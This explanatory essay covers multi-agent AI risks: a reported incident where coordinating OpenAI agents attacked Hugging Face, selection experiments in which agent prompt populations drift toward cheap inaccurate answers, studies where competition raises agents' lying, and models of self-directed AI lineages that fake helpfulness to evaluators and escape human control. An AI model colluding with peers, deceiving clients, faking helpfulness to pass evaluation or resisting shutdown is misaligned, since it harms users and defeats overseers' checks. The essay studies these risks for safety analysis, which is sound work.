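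Training may also explain the agents' readiness to help. In interviews reported by Understanding AI, Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents. The company gives the models tools for sending messages and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Brown said that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests.

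This is plausible, but Brown was speaking about OpenAI's models in general. OpenAI removed some details of the internal model's training from the investigators' report, so nobody outside the company can say how much cooperative training that model received. The training explanation also concerns where the behaviour came from. Such training could have produced many agents that are each inclined to help, or a group that functions as one agent, so this explanation does not compete directly with the other two readings.

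Other cases suggest that the incident was not a complete accident. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents pooled answers to a timed research task. The investigators believe that this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face, but they could see only the posts, not the agents' chains of thought. A tendency in the individual models explains the repeated habit of finding and helping peers better than a goal that arose once in one group.

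A common goal doesn't guarantee good coordination either. *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a test in which 50 OpenAI agents had three hours to build a thriving colony. The colony survived but never thrived, and four agents spent 11 minutes appointing someone to fertilise one block of wheat. OpenAI reported more success in September 2026, when it announced that 10,000 agents had solved a famous mathematical problem. But humans supplied the goal in both cases, so neither shows whether a group can acquire a goal that nobody gave it.

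On balance, the Hugging Face incident is best explained by many similar agents that wanted the same result and were unusually willing to help one another, probably in part because of training. The evidence does not rule out a collective agent, but nobody has yet shown that treating the group as a single agent predicts its behaviour better than this description of its members.

### What would tell the readings apart

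The most useful observation would be how agents behave when the group's interest conflicts with their own. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing its test and could give up that chance to raise the chances of 100 other agents by five percentage points each. The group would lose half an expected pass and gain five. A collective agent that wanted as many passes as possible would make the trade, while an agent that wanted only to pass its own test would refuse. An experimenter could vary the agent's loss and the others' gain to see which better predicts the agents' choices.

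An analyst could run a rough version of this test on the existing transcripts by collecting every request for a sacrifice and recording how the agent asked rated its own chances, how many others stood to benefit, and whether it agreed. If nearly all the volunteers already expected to fail their own tests, the case for a collective agent would be much weaker. Wijk and colleagues report individual cases but not rates across all requests.

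Even willingness to sacrifice would not establish collective agency, because each agent might have learned to care about its peers. To test the role of training, an experimenter would need to compare two versions of the same model, one trained alongside other agents and one trained alone, on the same tasks and with the same chance to communicate. If only the version trained with others formed teams and took risks for them, that training would be the likely cause. Small trials can be inexpensive. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial on training agents to communicate, gives an example that costs about $50, although small models may not behave like the one in the incident.

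To show that the group itself had a goal, an experimenter would have to change what the group could achieve without changing each member's own prospects or its concern for particular peers. The formal test of group agency requires that modelling the group as a single decision-maker correctly predicts its response to such changes. Removing the coordinators would provide further evidence, because a group with a stable goal should replace them and carry on. Something like this happened by accident early on 12 July, when all 11 of the agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped running. Activity fell sharply, but a large fraction of the other agents stopped at the same moment, so it is unclear whether activity fell because the group had lost its coordinators or just because far fewer agents were running.

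## How can selection change deployed agents without retraining?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves within hours by leaving messages for one another. A population of agents can also change much more slowly, with no contact between its members and no new training. This happens at the company that replaces its weakest sales agents each month with copies of the strongest. Biologists have studied this process, selection, for more than a century, and their tools apply to AI agents with little change.

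### Three conditions for selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation), some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential fitness), and parents that contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring that do so too (heredity). The population will evolve while all three hold.

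The principles don't mention genes. Lewontin points out that inheritance may be cultural, and that any entities that vary, reproduce and inherit may evolve. The entities don't have to compete for scarce resources either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total.

Owners of AI agents vary and copy the agents' configurations. A configuration is a model, a set of tools and a system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent reads before each task.

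| Condition | What can meet it among AI agents | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Owners use different models, prompts and tools | Every owner runs the same default agent |
| Heredity | A copied configuration behaves much like the original | An agent's success came from its circumstances, so copies do no better |
| Differential propagation | Users keep and copy agents that do well, and drop the rest | Owners never replace agents, or replace them at random |

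Vallinder and Hughes (2024) argue in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that deployed agents will meet all three conditions. Behaviour can pass from an older model to a newer one, or from one agent to another that reads its output, and users and developers will favour agents that do their jobs well. This argument does not establish how strongly the conditions hold outside the laboratory.

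Selection requires heredity, meaning that a copy must inherit what made the original succeed. Suppose one sales agent sold the most only because it served a rich district. If the company copies its prompt to a poor district, the copy will sell no more than the agent it replaced. The monthly replacement will still change the mix of prompts, but in no particular direction. When success does come from the prompt, heredity can be more reliable than in animals, because an owner can copy a prompt word for word.

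### The Price equation

The *Price equation*, which George Price developed for evolutionary genetics around 1970, separates selection from every other cause of change in a population's average. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in a form equivalent to

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}\left[w\,\Delta z\right]$$

Here $z$ is the trait of interest, such as an agent's accuracy, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in its average from one round to the next. The relative fitness $w$ is the number of copies an agent has in the next round, divided by the population average. An agent that survives counts as one copy of itself. $\Delta z$ is the difference in $z$ between an agent and its copies.

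The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. The other term, which Gardner calls transmission, covers everything else, including imperfect copying and any learning by the agents.

Suppose half the agents in a population are thorough and get 90% of answers right, while the other half are terse and get 10% right. Average accuracy is 0.5. Terse agents cost less to run, so owners favour them. By the next round each terse agent has left 1.5 copies on average and each thorough one 0.5. The covariance is the average of the products minus the product of the averages:

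$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,z) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 \times 0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 \times 0.1) - 1 \times 0.5 = 0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$$

The copies are exact, so $\Delta z$ is zero for every agent and the transmission term disappears. Average accuracy falls to 0.3, even though every agent is as accurate as it was when it was tested. Counting the agents gives the same average, since ten thorough and ten terse agents become five thorough and 15 terse, and $(5 \times 0.9 + 15 \times 0.1)/20 = 0.3$.

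If terse agents keep leaving three times as many copies as thorough ones, accuracy falls to 0.18 in the next round and about 0.13 in the one after. It can never fall below 0.1, because exact copying only changes the proportions of existing agents. The population can become worse than its worst original member only if new variants enter it.

The transmission term matters when the agents themselves change. Suppose owners improve their instructions during the first round, and every agent becomes 0.1 more accurate. The transmission term is then $+0.1$, and average accuracy falls from 0.5 to 0.4 instead of 0.3. Someone monitoring each agent separately would see them all improve while the average answer got worse.

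Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity, which follows from the definitions and makes no prediction. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that the equation gives a general definition of selection, much as the footballer's answer would tell a child what the game is about. A company with good records could use the equation to work out how much of a past change came from selection. To forecast the next change, it would need to know which agents owners will copy.

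### Correlated traits

In the example, owners copied the terse agents because they were cheap. Accuracy fell, though nobody wanted wrong answers, because the cheap agents were also the inaccurate ones. Accuracy here is a *correlated trait*, one that shifts because it is linked to another trait under selection.

The size of the shift depends on how strongly the traits are correlated. If half of the cheap agents and half of the expensive ones were accurate, average accuracy would stay at 0.5 even if owners favoured cheap agents just as strongly. The covariance between accuracy and copying would be zero, although the covariance between cost and copying would be as large as before.

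Correlated traits are a problem for anyone who tries to control agents through incentives. A buyer who pays by the token may think this affects only cost. But it can also select for or against accuracy, politeness or honesty if those traits correlate with cost in the population of agents, and the buyer may never have measured those correlations.

### Twenty agents in two markets

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. In each of 25 rounds, they gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem, such as $(60494 \times 65125) - (15306 \times 43936)$, with new five-digit numbers each round. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking off, and differed only in their system prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the first 20 prompts, which were variations on a short instruction to answer arithmetic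 questions and submit the number with a tool.

Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing but each output token cost one unit. An agent went bankrupt and left when its balance fell below zero. The experimenters then randomly picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round, had Claude reword its prompt, and gave the reworded prompt to a new agent.

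Under these rules, an agent breaks even in the accuracy market if it answers 80% of questions correctly, and in the token market if it uses 100 tokens per answer. The first agents averaged 37% accuracy and about 310 tokens per answer. At those rates, an agent in either market would lose more than 200 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round.

The agents couldn't have planned a response, because they had no memory of earlier rounds and no feedback, and the experimenters never told them how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt. The model that reworded the prompts was given none of this information either. Its instructions were only to rewrite the prompt "with variation", for example by adding or removing constraints.

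A neutral control had no payments. In each round, the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with agents whose prompts were reworded from those of randomly chosen agents. This keeps variation and heredity but removes differential propagation. The selection term in the Price equation then averages zero, so any consistent change must come from the rewording.

The experimenters ran each of the three conditions ten times and used the same arithmetic problems in all of them.

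| Average over ten runs | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% → 94% | 37% → 10% | 38% → 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 → 443 | 309 → 160 | 310 → 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of final agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

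Each market produced the trait it rewarded, but the agents' accuracy also collapsed in the token market, which did not reward it. No run of the token market ended with higher accuracy or higher token use than any run of the accuracy market.

The token market was probably still changing when the experiment stopped. At 160 tokens an answer, the average agent was losing 60 units a round, and two agents were going bankrupt in a typical round. By then, the average agent in the accuracy market was making about 70 units a round.

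Accuracy fell because it was closely linked to token use. The correlation between the two was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents in the experiment and 0.78 within the neutral control, so the markets did not create it. Language models get more multiplications right when they write out their working, which uses tokens. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because this link was already well known, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism clearly but doesn't show how often selection would move a trait that nobody expected to be linked.

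The evolved prompts are in ordinary English and show how the agents changed. In the accuracy market, late prompts included phrases such as "Double-check your calculations" and "you think out loud". Those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". None of the published fragments is an instruction to give wrong answers, so an inspector who read only the token-market prompts might take them for strict style rules.

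### How much of the change was selection?

The neutral control changed too, with accuracy rising by 29 percentage points and token use by 73, although neither change was statistically significant with ten runs (p = 0.12 and 0.13). Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't rule out a mutation bias, in which Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate whenever it rewords them.

Such a bias would strengthen the token market result, because accuracy fell sharply there even though rewording alone seems to raise it. Final accuracy was far below that of the neutral control (p = 0.005), and so was token use (p = 0.002).

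It weakens the result in the accuracy market. Final accuracy was still higher than in the neutral control (p = 0.041), but token use was not significantly higher (p = 0.21), so Pilgrim and colleagues don't attribute the rise in tokens to selection. The comparison probably understates the effect of selection a little, because the neutral control replaced almost three times as many agents per round as the accuracy market did, which gave any bias in the rewording more opportunities to build up.

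The lineages provide separate evidence of selection. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, every final agent descended from a single founding prompt. This never happened in the neutral control, where chance alone removed family lines and about seven of the 20 founding prompts still had descendants at the end of a run. The experimenters replaced agents at almost the same rate in both, so the difference comes from which agents left and which ones provided the new prompts. A population can thus end up with a single ancestor within 25 rounds, and a weakness inherited from that ancestor could affect every agent.

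Selection can also make a population respond to its circumstances when its members can't. The market populations are an artificial version of the school of fish whose inborn rules change over generations. Each agent had a fixed prompt and knew nothing about payments, but changing the payment rule produced a very different population. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore describe selection as an optimisation process that operates above the individual agent. Two payment rules are too few to show whether either population would pass the formal test for collective agency.

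Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is artificial. They describe it as "akin to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function", since the agents never trade, communicate or set prices. They used one model and one kind of task, and ran a pilot to adjust the population size, the number of rounds and the rewording instruction. The two markets differ in both the fine and the token charge, so the experiment can't show how either one alone affects the outcome.

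The experiment's most important omission is a market in which both traits affect the price. A real customer who got wrong answers 90% of the time would presumably leave if they noticed. Pilgrim and colleagues expect poor agents to do badly where users check the results, and think the danger lies in work that users can't or don't check. Their experiment covers only the extreme case, in which the buyer pays the same for any answer, so it doesn't show how much checking would prevent the collapse.

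### Cooperation across generations

Selection can also favour behaviour that most people would welcome. Vallinder and Hughes studied this with three models from 2024, so their results are now mainly of historical interest. Groups of 12 agents played the Donor Game, in which each player starts with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the players form random pairs, and one player in each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. Everyone becomes richer if everyone gives, but each player does better in the short run by keeping what it has.

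Players never met the same partner twice, so they couldn't return favours directly. But a donor could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, and some of how that recipient's partner had behaved earlier. Agents could therefore use reputation to reward generosity and punish meanness.

After each game, the experimenters kept the richer half of the agents and discarded the rest. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote strategies of their own. The experimenters repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each model.

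Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate in three of the five runs. Their strategies also became more elaborate. One first-generation agent opened with a donation of 40%, while one from the tenth generation opened with 62% and had detailed rules for punishing agents that donated little. Cooperation among GPT-4o agents declined in all five runs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend. The three successful Claude runs began with average donations of at least 50%, and the other two began with 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population may need some minimum level of initial generosity, although five runs are too few to establish that.

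They also tried a version in which a donor could pay to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's wealth. Claude populations did better with this option, which they used in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

This is selection between agents, because half of them disappear in every generation. Unlike the agents in the arithmetic markets, however, these agents knew the rules, including that the best-performing half would survive. They could reason about which strategies would succeed, so the change does not come from blind selection alone.

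The study also had no neutral control, and the transmission term may have been large. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may tend to revise advice in one direction, in which case cooperation could rise or fall even if the experimenters chose the survivors at random. Vallinder and Hughes say they would need further experiments to exclude this. They do report some evidence of selection, which favoured more generous agents in six generations of the best Claude run and two generations of the best GPT-4o run.

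### Competition that changes a single agent

Agents can also adapt to competition without any of them being removed or copied. Two experiments on dishonesty involve this kind of adaptation, which is easy to confuse with selection because the papers use the language of markets and evolution.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) retrained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The model wrote two messages about the same product, political candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message and, in one version, also on the audience's comments.

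The process selects messages by keeping the winners and discarding the losers, but it changes one model's weights rather than the mix of agents in a population. It therefore shows what competition can do through retraining, not through keeping and copying deployed agents.

After retraining on the choices and comments, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of the votes against those of its untrained version. The share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, an increase of 189%. The same training reduced the share for Llama from 7.78% to 5.53%. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour, though sometimes only slightly.

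The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and other demographic details instead of a biography. The retrained models still won more votes than the originals. On average, misleading sales pitches and populist campaign messages increased, as before, but disinformation in campaign messages didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. Competition for an audience can make a model less honest, but these results don't support a general rule that it does.

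In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their own instructions while the weights stayed fixed. In their simulated market, two agents bid for a contract, and each has a private profile that makes it an imperfect match. For example, one bidder for a website contract is cheap enough but needs 21 days, and the client wants the site in 14. GPT-4o plays both the client and an auditor that compares each bidder's statements with its profile. After a session, a bidder learns whether it won, reflects on why, and revises its strategy.

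When the instructions said nothing about lying, all six models won more often after one revision. GPT-5's win rate, for example, rose from 6% to 48%. The share of turns containing a falsehood rose by 12 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. Before the revision, 84% to 94% of sessions already contained at least one falsehood, so agents that already lied began lying more often.

The published figures for the period before the revision also seem inconsistent. The client had to choose one of two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100%, but the reported rates add up to no more than 12% for any model. Each bidder spoke only once at that stage, so the share of turns with a falsehood should equal the share of sessions with one, but the reported shares for GPT-5 are 64% and 94%. All six models changed in the same direction, but the size of the change is uncertain.

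Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in game theory means a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone uses it. Showing this would require a population in which honest and deceptive agents leave different numbers of copies. In their study, each agent revised its own instructions once, and success never led to copying.

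The evidence against honesty is also limited. In a follow-up, the experimenters advised some agents to win honestly and others to deceive, then tested the resulting strategies on nine new contracts. Qwen won all nine with deceptive strategies and 67% after advice to be honest. But the follow-up covered only ten scenarios and three models, and its basic instructions explicitly permitted lying. Gemini won every contract in the original setting after advice to be honest, although agents given that advice still made false statements in roughly 40% of their turns.

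Adaptation within agents and selection between them can reinforce each other. An agent that rewrites its own instructions creates a new variant. If that variant wins more contracts, its owner has a reason to copy it, and other owners may too. In the Price equation, the rewriting appears in the transmission term and the copying in the selection term. A market that rewards deception could therefore become more deceptive even if only a few agents rewrite their instructions, as long as their owners copy the results.

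## Does such selection operate in real deployment, and how fast?

Companies drop AI agents that perform badly and copy those that perform well, so selection in the minimal sense very probably happens already. In the arithmetic markets, experimenters chose which agents to copy, but nobody makes that choice for all deployed agents at once. Researchers disagree about whether selection will make agents more harmful and whether people will keep control of it. It could also be slow. In one recent model, a population of AI systems looks well behaved for a human generation and then changes over centuries.

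### The argument from competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential agents will probably be selfish. If those agents are also more capable than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

Hendrycks argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, as Vallinder and Hughes later did. He adds that even a model trained from scratch inherits something from earlier ones, because developers reuse data and designs. Meeting the conditions shows that selection will occur, but not that it will outweigh deliberate design. Hendrycks argues that it will because firms that check every decision lose ground to firms that don't, so people gradually hand over more decisions to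 AI and remove more safeguards. He allows that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this.

"Selfish" is used here as a technical term for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent can do everything the first can and a little more, so Hendrycks expects it to do better on the whole. Similarly, an agent that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

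One of his real examples is the history of web browsers. Microsoft tried to keep people on Internet Explorer, but users kept running into errors and broken pages and moved to browsers such as Chrome. Microsoft eventually built a new browser on the technology behind Chrome. This is good evidence that selection works on deployed software, even against the wishes of a powerful company, but poor evidence that it favors selfishness, because users could see the faults and ended up with faster and more secure browsers.

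According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026) think current trends may soon produce AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They worry more about "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment, than "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction.

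### Dogs, cats and computer viruses

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but compare it to the domestication of animals. Breeders look ahead and choose the traits they want, such as docility. Even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish agents if the people choosing them want obedient ones.

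Dogs show how much selection can achieve. According to Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a dog that attacks a person usually dies or at least doesn't breed, so breeders have selected strongly against such attacks. Some breeds are aggressive towards other animals only because their breeders wanted that. On this account, an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them roam unsupervised.

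In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of his 2026 commentary in PNAS, Boudry argues that some of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's own examples count against them because they show domestication. Developers already improve prompts and whole models through repeated cycles of variation and selection, but people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at every stage. A commenter on Boudry's newsletter adds that computer viruses and worms have propagated themselves since the 1980s and have never come close to taking over the internet. That record is reassuring about simple programs, but it is weaker evidence about agents that could plan, or find and add new abilities.

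The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent AI systems would be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues note that Boudry also regards uncontrolled evolution as a serious threat and disputes only how close it is. Their reply begins with the precautionary principle from the Rio Declaration, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

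That is a reason to prepare early, but it isn't evidence that selection has begun to escape human control. It also justifies only cost-effective measures. The three researchers recommend centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete" in a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, and this would need a separate argument about its cost.

Ramsey and Tao dispute a different premise in their 2026 *Philosophy of Science* article, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. The arithmetic markets show how they could be right. Pilgrim and colleagues remark that the cheap, inaccurate agents look somewhat selfish in Hendrycks's sense, although no agent was pursuing its own interest. The harm came from bad answers, which spread because they were cheap. The population deteriorated even though it was fully domesticated, in that the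 experimenters had complete control over reproduction. Breeding against selfishness is therefore not enough to make a population safe.

### What would decide the dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on facts about deployment that companies could record.

| Question | Answer that supports Boudry and Friederich | Answer that supports the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the copying? | A person approves each new agent | Agents launch or pay for copies of themselves |
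| What do copies inherit? | Only the model, tools and prompt that the owner chose | Also memories, habits or code that the agent picked up while working |
| Can people see the trait that is changing? | Buyers check the work and leave if it gets worse | The trait shows only in work that nobody checks |

It is sometimes unclear whether copying is under human control. In the company that replaces its weakest sales agents every month, a person might review each prompt, or a script might make every decision from sales figures. The script carries out a human policy, but nobody checks what other traits it is selecting for. A log of who or what launched each agent, and why, would distinguish these cases.

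How AI agents inherit traits affects how fast they evolve and how well people can control them. Animals don't genetically pass on what they learn, but the HUN-REN press release says that evolvable AI will be able to inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics by taking in genes from unrelated bacteria. An agent might similarly find ready-made code that helps it survive and add it to its own. Its copies would then inherit that code, even though the owner had approved only the original agent.

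Even when people do all the copying, selection depends on what they can see. A dog breeder can usually tell whether a dog bites, but someone choosing among AI agents may see only how well each does on an evaluation. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) work out what happens when evaluators limit the replication of systems that appear not to help people. In their example, really helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, and faking it reduces growth by 15%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of the systems that don't fake helping, and they never detect the ones that do.

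| Penalty for appearing unhelpful | Growth of systems that help | Growth of systems that fake helping | Growth of systems that do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.910 |
| 30% | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| 90% | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.190 |

A system that neither helped people nor faced any penalty would have a growth of 1. Helpful systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, systems that ignore people grow fastest, and above it fakers do, because the penalty also falls on helpful systems that the evaluators misjudge. A breeder who can't see the trait directly may therefore get worse results by being stricter.

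Pilgrim and colleagues point out that most real AI systems already charge for tokens or limit them. Where users also don't check the answers, quality can decline unnoticed under ordinary commercial control, without any agent going feral. Decline in domesticated populations is therefore the more immediate concern, though this does not show how often such decline happens.

Regulators would need something more exact than "breeder" and "ecosystem". Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing risk management. It would examine the whole system around a model so that regulators know when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls on copying or inheritance.

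### A model of helpful and self-directed AI

Hendrycks stresses that evolution depends on the number of generations, not years, and imagines AI generations that last minutes. Lo and Zhao model much longer generations, each a cycle of training and deployment that they put at three months to a year.

The population consists of lineages, each a family of AI systems that share a model and infrastructure. An *instance* is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. In each generation, an instance either provides a service to people, which uses a fraction $c$ of its resources, or uses all its resources to replicate itself. Lo and Zhao call the first action aligned and the second self-directed. A lineage's *aligned share* is the proportion of its instances that take the aligned action, and its descendants inherit that share.

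Without shocks, self-directed lineages would outcompete aligned ones, because they don't take on the burden of helping people. But in each generation there is a probability $p$ of a shock that hits every instance at once, such as a failure of the shared model or a power supply. People then restore an aligned instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$. Helping people therefore sets a lineage back slightly in ordinary times but improves its chance of recovery after a shock.

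As with other insurance, a lineage can buy too much or too little. If people offer restoration but no other rewards, the aligned share that grows fastest in the long run is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1} - (1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1},$$

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The ratio $p/c$ compares how often the insurance pays out with what it costs. The next term is the loss of incentive when people restore self-directed instances by mistake. In the last term, $h_A$ is the lineage's ability to recover on its own and $h_H$ is the ability of people to restore it, so a lineage that can repair itself has less reason to help.

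Suppose shocks come in 5% of generations, helping carries a 10% penalty, people identify the right instances 98% of the time, and the lineage can't repair itself. Then $f^* = 0.5 - 0.95 \times 0.02/0.96 \approx 0.48$. If shocks instead come in 10% of generations, the penalty is 20%, and people identify the right instances 80% of the time, then $f^* = 0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.2/0.6 = 0.20$.

### How 0.87 can come before 0.20

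Lo and Zhao simulated what happens after people lose direct control over which systems replicate. They began with equal numbers of 101 types, whose aligned shares ranged from 0 to 1. For 40 AI generations, people reduced the replication of self-directed instances by 30% and gave extra resources mainly to aligned ones. Both measures then stopped, but people still preferentially restored aligned instances after shocks.

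In each of three cases with different values of $p$, $c$ and $s$, the average aligned share over the next 50 AI generations was at least 0.87. But selection eventually favours shares of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38.

The horizon of 50 AI generations represents one human generation, or 25 to 30 years, so each AI generation lasts about six months. The figure of 0.87 is an average over the whole period and over 500 random sequences of shocks, not the share at the end. The median time for a population to come within 0.05 of its long-run share ranged across cases from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, which is 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years.

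The change is slow because similar lineages grow at nearly the same rate. In the example with a long-run share of 0.48, a lineage with that share grows about 1.8% faster per AI generation than a fully aligned one. After 50 generations, its size relative to the aligned lineage has grown by a factor of about 2.4. Its advantage over a lineage with a share of 0.6 is 0.13% per generation, which adds up to about 7% over the same period.

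A test lasting one human generation, far longer than any real test, would mostly measure the effect of the earlier controls, and all three populations would look safe. But in Lo and Zhao's illustration, the human population needs an aligned share above one third to keep growing once AI becomes very abundant, and the aligned share in one of the three populations eventually falls to 0.20.

A short test could also show a misleading trend. Less aligned lineages always gain ground between shocks, because they give up nothing to help others and have no shock to recover from. If shocks come in 2% of generations, a test of 50 generations has a 36% chance of containing none. A test without shocks would show alignment falling even in a population whose aligned share should rise in the long run. A test that happened to include several shocks could mislead in the opposite direction.

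Selection can also be much faster. Suppose people stop distinguishing between aligned and self-directed instances, and helping lowers an instance's fitness by 5%. The ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed instances then falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 generations. A population that began 99% aligned would be 88% aligned after 50 generations, 37% after 100 and 4% after 150. A test over the first 50 generations would again miss most of the decline.

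### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that AI systems need people to restore them. All three simulated cases assume that lineages cannot recover on their own. If shocks come in 2% of generations and helping reduces fitness by 10%, selection favours zero alignment once lineages' own ability to recover reaches about a fifth of what people can provide, however accurately people choose which lineages to restore. Growth in the AI population can have the same effect as better self-repair if people can restore only a limited number of instances, because each instance then gets less help.

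People also have to keep choosing carefully, which takes resources. If everyone benefits equally from well-behaved AI, those who skip the checking do better than those who do it, and in the model the checkers eventually disappear. This also weakens the comparison with domestic animals, because a dog's owner gains directly from a dog that doesn't bite, while most of the benefit of a company's careful vetting of its agents may go to others.

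Lo and Zhao also assume that instances in a lineage act independently, so some help while others don't. If all of them took the same action in each generation, the lineage couldn't hedge, and selection would normally favour either full alignment or none. Real copies of one model probably fall between these two cases, since they tend to reason alike but receive different instructions.

The timescale depends on what counts as a generation. A company that copies prompts every day could get through 600 generations in under two years. But we can't simply rescale the result, because the chance of a shock and the loss from helping are both defined per generation. If shocks were no more frequent in calendar time, a smaller fraction of the shorter generations would contain one, and selection would favour a smaller share of aligned agents unless the loss per generation also fell.

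Nobody has good estimates of these quantities. Lo and Zhao say there is no record from which to estimate how often the kind of shock they model occurs. They drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they consider illustrative, assuming no self-repair and no rewards beyond restoration. Selection favoured enough alignment for human survival in only 2.4% of them. When people also rewarded instances in ordinary times with a fifth of their normal yield, again favouring aligned ones, the figure rose to 36.4%. Lo and Zhao warn against reading either figure as a probability of what will happen, but the comparison suggests that regular rewards for good behaviour could matter more than help after rare disasters.

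## What can go wrong in a large economy of different agents?

A large economy can fail even if selection leaves its mix of agents unchanged. The agents react to one another, many run on the same few models, and they read text that other agents wrote. Any of these links can spread a small fault widely.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems, examines failures that could harm a large part of society. In its first scenario, agents trade electricity at every level from single households to cross-border markets. The agents may copy one another and make prices swing, or settle on high prices without agreeing to. Different kinds of agents may together make prices move chaotically, and agents may develop their own ways of communicating. In the second scenario, set in social services, many separate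 assessments of a person gradually turn into a lasting score that affects what help the person can get.

Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* describes a study that finds several patterns across fields, including falling quality as agents learn from one another's output, echo chambers, concentration of power, tight coupling between agents, and small changes that have large effects. The study's scenarios show how such failures could develop, but not how likely they are.

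### How reactions add up

A feedback loop can depend on nothing more than the number of agents. Suppose that whenever a share price falls, some agents sell and others buy, and each pushes the price by 1% of the latest fall. If $x_t$ is the fall in round $t$, $s$ the number of agents that sell and $b$ the number that buy, then

$$x_{t+1} = 0.01\,(s - b)\,x_t.$$

With 50 sellers and no buyers, an initial fall of 1% leads to further falls of 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and the price drops by about 2% in total. With 150 sellers, the next falls are 1.5%, 2.25% and 3.4%, and they keep growing until something stops them. In a test with 50 agents, the market would have looked stable.

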